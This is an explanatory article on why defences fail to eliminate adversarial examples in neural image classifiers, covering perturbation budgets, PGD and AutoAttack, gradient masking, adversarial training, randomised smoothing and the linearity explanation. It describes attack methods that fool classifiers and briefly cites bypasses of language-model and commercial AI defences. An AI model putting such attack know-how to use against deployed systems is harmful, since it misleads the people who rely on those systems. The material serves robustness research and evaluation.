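# Why defences do not eliminate adversarial examples: overfitting, limited data and unclear class boundaries in neural networks

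## What an adversarial example is and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning system, most often an image, that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that the system gives it the wrong label. The change is usually too small for a person to notice. Researchers have known of the effect in neural networks since 2013 and have been proposing defences ever since. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, partly because an image is a list of numbers, so the size of a change to it is easy to state exactly.

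### Classifiers, boundaries and perturbations

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and returns a score for each class, f_1(x), f_2(x) and so on. The class with the highest score becomes the label. A neural network is one such function, built from many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers in those layers, called weights, until the network labels a set of examples correctly.

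If a network scores a picture 4.1 for cat, 3.9 for dog and lower for everything else, it labels the picture cat. A small change to the pixels in the right direction makes the two scores equal, and a slightly larger one changes the label to dog. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) define the decision boundary between classes i and j as the set of inputs x where the two classes' scores are equal, f_i(x) = f_j(x), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. The label changes only at the part of this set where the two tied scores are also the highest, which is what "decision boundary" normally means.

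Now take an image x with correct label y, and let δ be a perturbation, a list of small numbers to add to the pixels. The altered image x + δ is an adversarial example if it meets two conditions:

- the highest-scoring class of f(x + δ) is not y;
- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of size, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Without this limit, swapping a cat picture for a dog picture would count as an adversarial example, because it changes the label.

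### How researchers found the effect

Security researchers studied the problem first. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked classifiers that tell malicious PDF files from harmless ones by counting keywords. Their attacker could add keywords but not remove any, because deleting content can corrupt the file. Against a linear classifier, which weighs each count and adds up the results, five to ten additions nearly always got a malicious file through. The attack worked almost as well when the attacker could not inspect the detector and instead trained a stand-in on 100 files labelled by the real detector. Neural networks initially resisted the attack much better because their output was so flat far from the boundary that the attacker's search had no slope to follow. Adding a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones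 let the search continue.

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network labelled correctly and used a standard optimisation method to search for the smallest change that would make the network give a chosen wrong label. They succeeded on every image they tried, for every network they studied. In one set of photographs, the network labelled every altered version "ostrich".

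The direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size, so random noise is much less effective than an adversarial perturbation. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, and the classifier still classified 51% of them correctly. Perturbations about a sixteenth of that size, designed to fool a particular network, reduced its accuracy to zero.

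They also found that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that one network often mislabels examples made for another. To test this, they split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained separate networks on them. They then altered test images just enough to make a network trained on the first half mislabel them.

| Images altered to defeat the first network | Error of a different design, same half | Error of the same design, other half |
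|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient change | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same direction, enlarged to 0.1 per pixel | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 per pixel | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The 5.9% is modest, though more than double the 2.4% that noise of similar size produced. A modest rate is roughly what one would expect from changes that only just cross the first network's boundary. Slightly larger changes in the same direction fooled, 43% of the time, a network that shared no training images with the first. These were small networks on an easy task, but any later explanation has to account for the result. Errors that other networks share are hard to explain by accidents of one training run or one sample of data.

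Transfer also lets an attacker fool a network without access to it. But transfer is uneven, and a defence can weaken it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, using a network they had trained to resist perturbations. Attacks on the network itself cut its accuracy from 87.3% to 45.8%. Examples made for an independently trained copy cut it only to 64.2%, and examples made for an undefended network barely lowered it.

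### CIFAR-10 and its usual budget

Much of the research on defences uses CIFAR-10, a public collection of colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each picture is 32 × 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, so it consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. One can think of the picture as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

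Researchers usually measure the size of a perturbation with one of two norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one of the 3,072 values. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031. Each colour value is stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower every value by at most eight levels.

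Eight levels sounds like very little, but the attacker may spend it on all 3,072 values at once. The L2 length of the largest such change is

√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74.

The usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, less than a third of that. Each budget allows changes that the other forbids. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker move a single colour value by half its range, which the L∞ rule forbids. Spread evenly over the image, the same budget comes to about two levels per value. For scale, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give 512 as the expected squared distance between two images of random noise, so they are about 22.6 apart.

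The budget of eight levels is a convention. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended classifiers, adopted budgets from earlier work, which had chosen them so that any change within the budget should leave the true label the same. That mostly holds, though perhaps not always. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people images altered to attack their best network and estimated that about one in ten no longer fitted its original label. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the budget is unrealistically strong. It is still widely used. Of the 186 defended models that Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gathered from the ranking, 98 were CIFAR-10 models at 8/255.

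### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy asks for more. An image counts only if the classifier gives the right label to every version of it within the budget:

robust accuracy = share of test images (x, y) for which f labels x + δ as y for all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

An image counts against robust accuracy if even one perturbation within the allowed size makes the network misclassify it. Robust accuracy can therefore be far lower than clean accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues report an ordinary, undefended network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's set has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%.

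The trouble lies in the words "for all". Nobody can try every perturbation, and computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, meaning that no known method does it in reasonable time as the problem grows. So researchers attack. If an attack finds a perturbation that changes the label, the image has certainly failed. If the attack finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the attack may have been too weak. The published number is therefore the share of images that survived the attacks somebody ran, and the true figure can be lower but never higher. (Mathematical certificates work from the other side and give a lower bound, which Croce and colleagues describe as often far too pessimistic.)

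The workhorse among attacks is projected gradient descent. It relies on the loss, a number that grows as the network becomes less confident in the correct class, and on the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. In the L∞ case the procedure runs like this:

1. Start from a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image.
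3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Cut back any change that exceeds ε, and any pixel value that leaves the valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Ten steps of 2/255 each is a common setting during training; tests generally use more.

The method can fail badly, which makes a defence look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a CIFAR-10 defence on which a gradient attack using the standard loss left 79.67% of test images correctly labelled, while a broader set of attacks left 40.22%. The network's scores were so large that it assigned the correct class a probability of almost exactly 1, and the computer rounded nearly all of the gradient to zero. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which changes no label, was enough to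 make the attack work again. This is a case of gradient masking, in which misclassified images still exist close to the originals but the gradient no longer leads to them.

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, now the standard test. It runs four attacks in sequence, each one only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break:

- projected gradient descent with the standard loss and a step size that adjusts itself;
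- the same method with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores;
- an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- a random search that uses no gradients at all.

AutoAttack deliberately combines different attacks, since a defence that makes one fail seldom makes them all fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 defended models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them.

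They offered it as a minimal test, and it remains one. RobustBench excludes several kinds of defence, including networks that give random outputs, because a fixed set of attacks cannot reliably measure their robustness. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence, is a better check for those defences and for any suspicious result.

### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence puts the attack inside the training process. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small on unaltered examples. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it, looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst perturbation of each example:

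min over θ of E { max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) }

Here E is the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximum finds the perturbation within the attacker's budget that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum finds the weights that make the resulting average loss as small as possible. In practice, training alternates between the two. It runs a few steps of projected gradient descent on each image in a batch, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation.

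The formula guarantees that if the true inner maximum is small for an image, no attack within the budget can change that image's label. This guarantee has two limits in practice. First, projected gradient descent only approximates the maximum, so a worse perturbation may exist that training never used. Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around an image and kept arriving at perturbations of nearly equal loss, which is evidence against a much worse one but not proof. Second, training can only reduce the loss around the images in the training set, so the loss around new images may still be large.

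### Three separate questions

Arguments about why defences fall short often run together three questions that can have different answers.

Whether the true classes overlap depends on the data, so no training method can change it. If some pictures are as much cat as dog, every classifier will make errors on them. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in the L∞ norm, nearly seven times the perturbation budget.

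Yang and colleagues proved that if classes are at least 2ε apart everywhere, giving each input the label of the nearest class produces a perfectly robust classifier. It is not enough for the classes not to overlap. If two classes share no images but are less than 2ε apart somewhere, some point between them is within ε of both, so any label it gets is wrong for one of them. Labelling by nearest class requires knowing where every class lies, including all the images nobody has collected.

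Training may fail to find a robust classifier even when one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, yet every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51%, about the same as guessing at random between two classes. The learner fails there because it has too little data. It could also lack computing time. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) proves that for some tasks the examples contain enough information to determine a robust classifier, but a broad class of learning algorithms cannot feasibly extract it.

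## What defences have achieved and how they fall short

An attacker who changes each colour value by at most eight levels can make an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier mislabel every test image. Under the same limit, the strongest standard attacks now fail on about three quarters of the images when used against the best defended classifiers. Most of this improvement comes from adversarial training. The remaining quarter has been hard to reduce, however, and defended networks make more mistakes on unaltered images than undefended ones do. Many other defences turned out to protect far less than their designers had measured.

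### The best results so far

Bunzel compared all 186 defended models in the RobustBench ranking with undefended classifiers for the same datasets. The ranking has separate lists for different datasets and budgets. Two use CIFAR-10, one uses CIFAR-100, and one uses ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-100 has as many pictures as CIFAR-10 but divides them among 100 classes, so each class has 600 examples instead of 6,000.

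| Dataset and budget | Defended models | Most robust model, clean accuracy | Most robust model, robust accuracy | Best undefended model, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The leader on every list uses MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small fluctuations in the internal features of an already trained robust network. On CIFAR-10, the leading model against attacks of up to 8/255 mislabels about one unaltered image in sixteen, compared with one in 200 for the best undefended model. An attacker can still make it mislabel about one in five of the images it would otherwise label correctly.

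A perfect score is probably impossible with perturbations of this size. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about one attacked image in ten no longer fits its original label. If that is right, the highest achievable score is about 90%, and the leading defence is some 15 points below it.

The newest model in Bunzel's data dates from 2024, and two papers from June 2026 report figures in the same range. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, add random noise to each image, smooth it with a filter that preserves edges, and pass the result to an adversarially trained network. Their best model reaches 90.12% clean accuracy and 74.32% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly below the MeanSparse model. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reports a higher robust accuracy of 76.4%, with a clean accuracy of 91.9%. Wang took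 a network that scored 74.1% and replaced its final step with one that assigns each image to the class with the nearest stored prototype. The 76.4% comes from Wang's own set of attacks, so it cannot be compared directly with the ranked results. Both designs also interfere with the gradients that most attacks follow, which makes their robustness harder to measure.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on defences usually compare a new robust model with earlier robust models. Bunzel instead measured how much clean accuracy a user loses by choosing a defended model over an undefended one. The loss depends on which undefended model is used for comparison, so Bunzel used several. The table gives the average loss in percentage points.

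| Dataset and budget | Against the best undefended model | Against the same or a related architecture | Against exactly the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

Comparing a robust model with the best undefended model overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the undefended model often has a better architecture. Matching architectures cuts the measured loss by roughly a third to a half. However, for 94 of the 184 models matched, Bunzel used a related architecture because no published figure existed for the exact one. Excluding those 94 changes the CIFAR-10 figures little. It lowers the CIFAR-100 loss by 3.5 points, but that average then covers only ten models.

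Defended models generally have lower clean accuracy than comparable undefended models, by any count. The largest lead any defended model had over its undefended match was 0.40 points. The loss has shrunk over time, most clearly on ImageNet, where the average clean accuracy of defended models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. The best undefended model improved by only about 3.5 points in the same period.

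We need to explain why a fifth of the correctly labelled images remain open to attack, and why resisting attacks on the others reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The loss of accuracy is puzzling because Yang and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 training classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust on them.

### How a defence can hide the gradient

An example in one dimension shows how gradient masking can disable an attack without making the classifier more robust.

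Suppose an input is a single number x between 0 and 1. A classifier computes a score s(x) and labels the input "dog" if the score is at least 0.5 and "cat" otherwise. Without a defence, s(x) = x. An attacker starts with a cat at x = 0.47 and can change x by at most ε = 0.05. The slope of the score is 1, so an attacker who follows it increases x, reaches 0.50 after a change of only 0.03, and changes the label to "dog".

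Now add a defence that rounds every input down to the nearest tenth before scoring it:

s(x) = ⌊10x⌋ / 10

This score changes in steps. From 0.40 to just below 0.50 it is exactly 0.4, so the slope at 0.47 is zero, and projected gradient descent has no direction to move in and stays where it started. But the decision boundary has not moved. The score still jumps to 0.5 at x = 0.50, and the rounded classifier gives every input the same label as the original did, so its adversarial examples remain.

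In this example, one random starting point in five would land beyond 0.50 and expose the trick. Random starting points help much less with 3,072 colour values, because random changes rarely fool a network. An attacker who knows about the rounding can instead compute the slope as if the rounding were absent. The slope is then 1 again, and the search proceeds as before.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes three ways defences produce this effect. Some include an operation such as rounding, which has no useful gradient. Some add randomness, so that the gradient differs each time the attacker computes it. Others run an image through a network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input, which can make the gradient extremely small or extremely large.

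A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Since a white-box attacker can also run the black-box attack, gradient attacks should do at least as well. If they fail where black-box attacks succeed, the gradients are probably misleading. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) recommends this comparison, but notes that distinguishing real robustness from adversarial examples being harder to find is not trivial, since a defence can provide both.

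Stalder and colleagues' filter seems to be such a mixture. Because the noise is random, they also ran a version of AutoAttack that averages the gradient over many draws of the noise. For one mid-sized network, the noise and filter raised robust accuracy from 61.60% to 68.56% under ordinary AutoAttack, but only to 63.68% under the averaging version. Heavier filtering kept more of the improvement, and their best model's accuracy was only 1.3 points lower under the averaging version, at 73.00%. They also found unusually large gains against perturbations bigger than the standard budget. These gains shrank under an attack built to get around the filter, and they suspect that gradient masking explains the difference.

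Wang ran into this problem while designing the defence. An early version computed its class prototypes only from the network's predictions on the current batch of images. That version seemed robust until Wang attacked the underlying network directly and passed the resulting images to the defended one. The final version mixes in prototypes computed from the whole training set. Its output can still jump where it makes a hard choice between classes, so Wang also tested it with attacks on two smoother stand-ins and with a search that uses no gradients.

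### The record of broken defences

Gradient masking was very common in early defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed robustness even against an attacker with full access to the network. They left out defences with a mathematical certificate of robustness. Seven of the remaining nine relied on obfuscated gradients, their name for gradient masking that the defence itself causes. They developed ways around all three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

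Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, but this helped less than one might expect. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, even though the original evaluations had included attempts at adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each has to be tailored to a particular defence.

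That conclusion is hard to reconcile with ranking defences by a fixed set of attacks. RobustBench argues that AutoAttack is accurate enough in most cases if the ranking restricts which defences may enter. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks and aims to show the lowest known robust accuracy for each model. This seems a reasonable compromise for conventional adversarially trained networks, whose gradients are mostly informative.

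Even conventional networks have produced surprises. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a review of methods for testing robustness, collects several recent ones:

- Diffusion purification uses an image generator to add noise to an input and then remove it, in the hope of removing the perturbation as well. Its measured robustness collapsed in 2025, when researchers computed the gradients correctly and sampled the random noise often enough.
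- TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some combinations of training settings.
- A newer attack, which corrects for one part of the loss drowning out another, did more damage than AutoAttack to 16 of 20 defended models.

Adversarial training's gains have survived years of attacks that defeated other defences, though the published figures for its robustness have tended to fall.

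The weakness also persists outside research benchmarks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that basic methods known for about a decade still mislead commercial AI systems that answer questions about images, and describes the robustness of such systems as a largely unsolved problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve defences for language models, most of them with attack success rates above 90%, although most of the defences were originally reported to have rates near zero.

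### Randomised smoothing and certified robustness

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size can change the label, whatever method the attacker uses. Randomised smoothing is the certified method that has scaled best to large networks, and it needs no knowledge of what happens inside them.

The method turns an ordinary classifier f into a smoothed classifier g by a vote:

1. Take the image x and make many copies of it.
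2. Add fresh random noise to every colour value of every copy, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
3. Let f label each noisy copy.
4. Return the label that occurs most often.

Let p_a be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label, and p_b the probability of the runner-up. The label of g then stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b)),

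as *Variational Randomized Smoothing* and other work on the method state it. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into the matching z.

The formula follows from a limit on how much shifting the image can change the vote. Moving the image by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r. If r is small, the old and new clouds overlap so much that most of the votes cannot change. In the worst case, the winner's share drops from p_a to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_a) − r/σ), while the runner-up's share rises from p_b to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_b) + r/σ). The two shares become equal at r = R. The argument uses only f's vote shares, so it works for any network.

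Suppose that σ = 0.25 and that 90% of the noisy copies get the label "cat". The runner-up can have at most the other 10%, a simplification that *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) also uses. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28,

R ≈ 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32.

No change to the image with an L2 length below 0.32 can change the smoothed classifier's prediction from "cat". This guarantee is below the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5. To certify the prediction up to 0.5 at this noise level, about 97.7% of the noisy copies would have to be classified as "cat".

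In practice, one estimates p_a from a finite number of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower bound, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than with certainty. This also limits the radius. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p_a exceeds about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 0.95 at σ = 0.25. The L∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an L2 length of 1.74, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify it at this noise level. Adding more noise would extend the radius, but the network would then have to recognise noisier images.

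Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the guarantee is tight, meaning that the vote shares alone cannot justify a larger radius. On ImageNet, their classifier was both correct and certified at an L2 radius of 0.5 on 49% of images. No other kind of certified defence had worked on ImageNet. The radius is small, however. A standard ImageNet input has about 150,000 colour values, and a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over them alters each by about a third of one brightness level.

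Other methods compute certificates from the network itself. Interval bound propagation, for instance, takes the range of values allowed for each pixel and calculates, layer by layer, the range each class's score can reach. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, no perturbation within the allowed range can succeed. These methods need no random votes, but they take more time and memory as the network grows, and they work only with some architectures. The software can also contain bugs, and Talluri cites a test set that revealed some in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

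### Why a certificate is not yet security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that users are likely to think a certificate proves more than it does. It guarantees that the label stays the same for images close to the one the system received, but not that the label is right. They give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same class with a probability of 0.75. This classifier gets a certificate for every image, even though most of its labels are wrong.

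An attacked image can also receive a certificate. In a laboratory test, the researcher knows the true label and certifies the original image, but a deployed system receives only the image that the attacker sends. If that image is far enough inside the wrong class that its neighbours get the same wrong label, the system certifies that label.

This objection applies only when the attacker can change an image by more than the certified radius, which is easy to imagine with radii as small as those above. If the attacker can change an image by at most ε, and the received image has a certified radius larger than ε, the original lies inside the certified region and must have had the same label. The attack therefore did not change the label, although it may have been wrong from the start.

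Cullen and colleagues raise three further concerns. Certificates for L2 or L∞ changes do not normally cover rotating or shifting a picture, which can alter almost every pixel value while leaving the content recognisable. An attacker who can see the certificates can also find adversarial examples more efficiently by skipping the certified regions, where the label does not change. Finally, an operator who trusts the word "guaranteed" may leave out other safeguards. They conclude that a missing certificate is the only reliable signal for an operator today. That goes rather far, because a sufficiently large certificate does rule out a bounded attack, although few real attackers keep within a bound.

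### Robustness to one kind of change

Adversarial training has a similar limit. An L∞ budget of 8/255 confines the attacker to a small box around the image. Training pushes the decision boundary out of that box, but the training loss has no term for inputs outside it, so the boundary may lie just beyond the box in a direction that nobody tested.

Suppose a classifier outputs "dog" if one particular colour value is above 0.5 and "cat" otherwise, and this value is 0.3 in every cat picture and 0.7 in every dog picture. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change the value by only about 0.03, so robust accuracy is 100%. An L2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change it by up to 0.5 if the rest of the picture stays the same. A change of just over 0.2 flips any prediction, so robust accuracy is zero.

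*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests changes that are concentrated in a similar way but much larger. The attacker may choose a few pixels and give them any colour, but must leave the rest unchanged. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change with an L2 length of about 1.73, which is more than three times the usual L2 budget and visible to a person. But a picture with a few altered pixels normally still shows the same object, so a classifier that changes its label has made a mistake.

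Networks can be trained on pixel attacks, but the same paper found that the gradients of such networks are misleading. Networks trained against a gradient-based pixel attack labelled 75–84% of the test images correctly under that kind of attack, but only 35–61% under a random search, which chose pixels blindly and kept any change that increased the loss. On these networks, the gradient tended to rank the less effective pixels ahead of the more effective ones.

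Models can be trained against several kinds of change at once, but the worst-case results so far are poor. Talluri found that leading CIFAR-10 models were 23.5 percentage points less accurate under the most damaging kind of attack than on average across different kinds. Talluri also cites a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 defended models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved from model to model, but accuracy fell below random guessing when the attacker could choose the most harmful combination of attack and strength for each model.

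## Small changes that add up across many inputs

A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, so with thousands of inputs, changes too small to notice one by one can add up to a large change in the score. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that neural networks are vulnerable in the same way because they are too close to linear. Earlier explanations attributed adversarial examples to the networks' extreme nonlinearity, meaning that their scores bend sharply between nearby inputs.

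### The arithmetic of a linear score

Take a linear score with n inputs:

s(x) = w·x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_nx_n.

An attacker may change each input by at most ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every term then goes up, and the score rises by

ε × (|w_1| + |w_2| + … + |w_n|) = ε × m × n,

where m is the average absolute weight.

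A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 inputs. If the average absolute weight is 0.01 and the attacker can change each input by up to 8/255, the usual budget, the attacker can move the score by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96. If the sign of the score decides the label, this can flip the label of every picture whose score is within 0.96 of zero.

Now suppose that the signs are random. Most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change in the score is only

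ε × m × √n ≈ 0.0314 × 0.01 × 55.4 ≈ 0.017.

If the weights are of equal size, the chosen change is therefore √n times as effective as the random one, or about 55 times here. If they follow a normal distribution, the ratio is about 0.8√n, or 44. The same reasoning would explain why Szegedy and colleagues found random noise so much less effective than adversarial perturbations.

Networks usually start training with weights of typical size 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs, which keeps their scores from growing with n. The damage in the formula therefore grows as n × 1/√n = √n, so doubling the number of inputs multiplies the damage by about 1.4 rather than 2. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved this growth for most common architectures before training, and found in experiments that it persists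 afterwards unless training strongly penalises large gradients.

### The one-step attack and the panda

Neural networks are not linear, but their designers favour nearly linear components because these are easier to train. A common one, the ReLU, passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero, so a ReLU network consists of many linear pieces joined together. If a network is nearly linear around an image, the gradient of the loss can take the place of the weights, and the best perturbation is

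δ = ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x).

Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It computes only one gradient per image, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had run a slow optimisation for each image.

Their demonstration, which became the best-known picture in the field, changed every colour value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, which is one brightness level after the network GoogLeNet rescales its inputs. The two pictures look identical, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered one a gibbon. *Adversarial Examples*, a set of notes on the paper, gives the network's confidence as 57.7% for "panda" before the change and 99.3% for "gibbon" after it.

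The attack also worked on whole test sets. On MNIST, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range raised the error rate to 99.9% for a simple linear classifier and 89.4% for a neural network. A network for CIFAR-10 mislabelled 87.15% of the altered pictures. When Goodfellow and colleagues kept moving an image in the same direction, the scores changed along nearly straight lines and the wrong label persisted over a wide range. Adversarial examples therefore seem to fill broad regions, which helps explain why they transfer to a second network whose gradient points only roughly the same way.

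*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* also suggests that neural networks trained on the same task resemble one linear classifier. It tests this by altering images to fool a neural network and then giving them to a linear classifier. When both made a mistake, the linear classifier chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs near a stored pattern, chose the same wrong class as the neural network in 54.3% of their shared mistakes. Linear behaviour may therefore explain much of the transfer of adversarial examples between models, though the paper does not attribute all of it to linearity.

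Two simple defences failed, as the arithmetic would suggest. Training on images with random changes of ±ε left the error rate under attack at 86.2%, because random changes barely affect the score and the network learns little from them. Twelve networks voting together still mislabelled 91.1% of images altered to fool the whole group. However, training on examples generated by the attack, an early form of adversarial training, reduced the error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%.

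### Linear problems without adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the argument covers the change in the score but leaves out the score itself. Adding pixels to a picture increases the effect of the attacker's change, but it also increases the original score, so the ratio between them can stay the same.

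One experiment tested whether adding inputs makes a classifier easier to fool, using a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Enlarging the images from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels multiplied the number of inputs by about 50. The L2 length of the perturbation needed to make the classifier mislabel 99% of the test digits rose from 4.6 to 31, but the root-mean-square change per pixel stayed at about 0.16, so the extra inputs had not made the classifier easier to fool.

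This result is compatible with the √n growth because the two rest on different assumptions about how the weights relate to the image. High dimension helps the attacker when the weights are weakly aligned with the image. In the earlier example with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, suppose that every input is 0.5 above or below a middle grey. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, the terms in the score mostly cancel and its size is typically about 0.28, so the attacker's change of 0.96 easily reverses it. If every weight has the same sign as its input's difference from grey, nothing cancels and the score is about 15.4, so the same attack removes only 6% of it.

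Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem in which the alignment is perfect. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and equal weights on the right. An attacker has to turn the whole right half mid-grey to reach the decision boundary, which means changing every pixel there by 0.5, about 16 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. A person would also place that image halfway between the classes, so the classifier has no adversarial examples even though it is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

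Linear behaviour in many dimensions is therefore not sufficient for adversarial examples. It also does not predict how small a perturbation can fool a classifier. The changes that fool a linear classifier on MNIST are plainly visible and look roughly like an average 3 with an average 7 subtracted, while the change to the panda is invisible and looks like noise when magnified. Tanay and Griffin's explanation is that training can tilt the boundary until it lies close to the data, which is discussed in the next section as a form of overfitting.

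### Why more steps help

If the loss were exactly linear over the allowed perturbations, the one-step attack would find the worst one, and further steps would gain nothing. Yet many-step attacks are much stronger, at least against defended networks. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step adversarial examples resist one-step attacks fairly well but still fail against many-step attacks.

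Ordinary tests also show signs of curvature. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* reports that the one-step attack produced error rates of about 63–69% on ImageNet for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness levels. On a linear model, a budget 16 times as large would move the scores 16 times as far, so errors should rise much more steeply.

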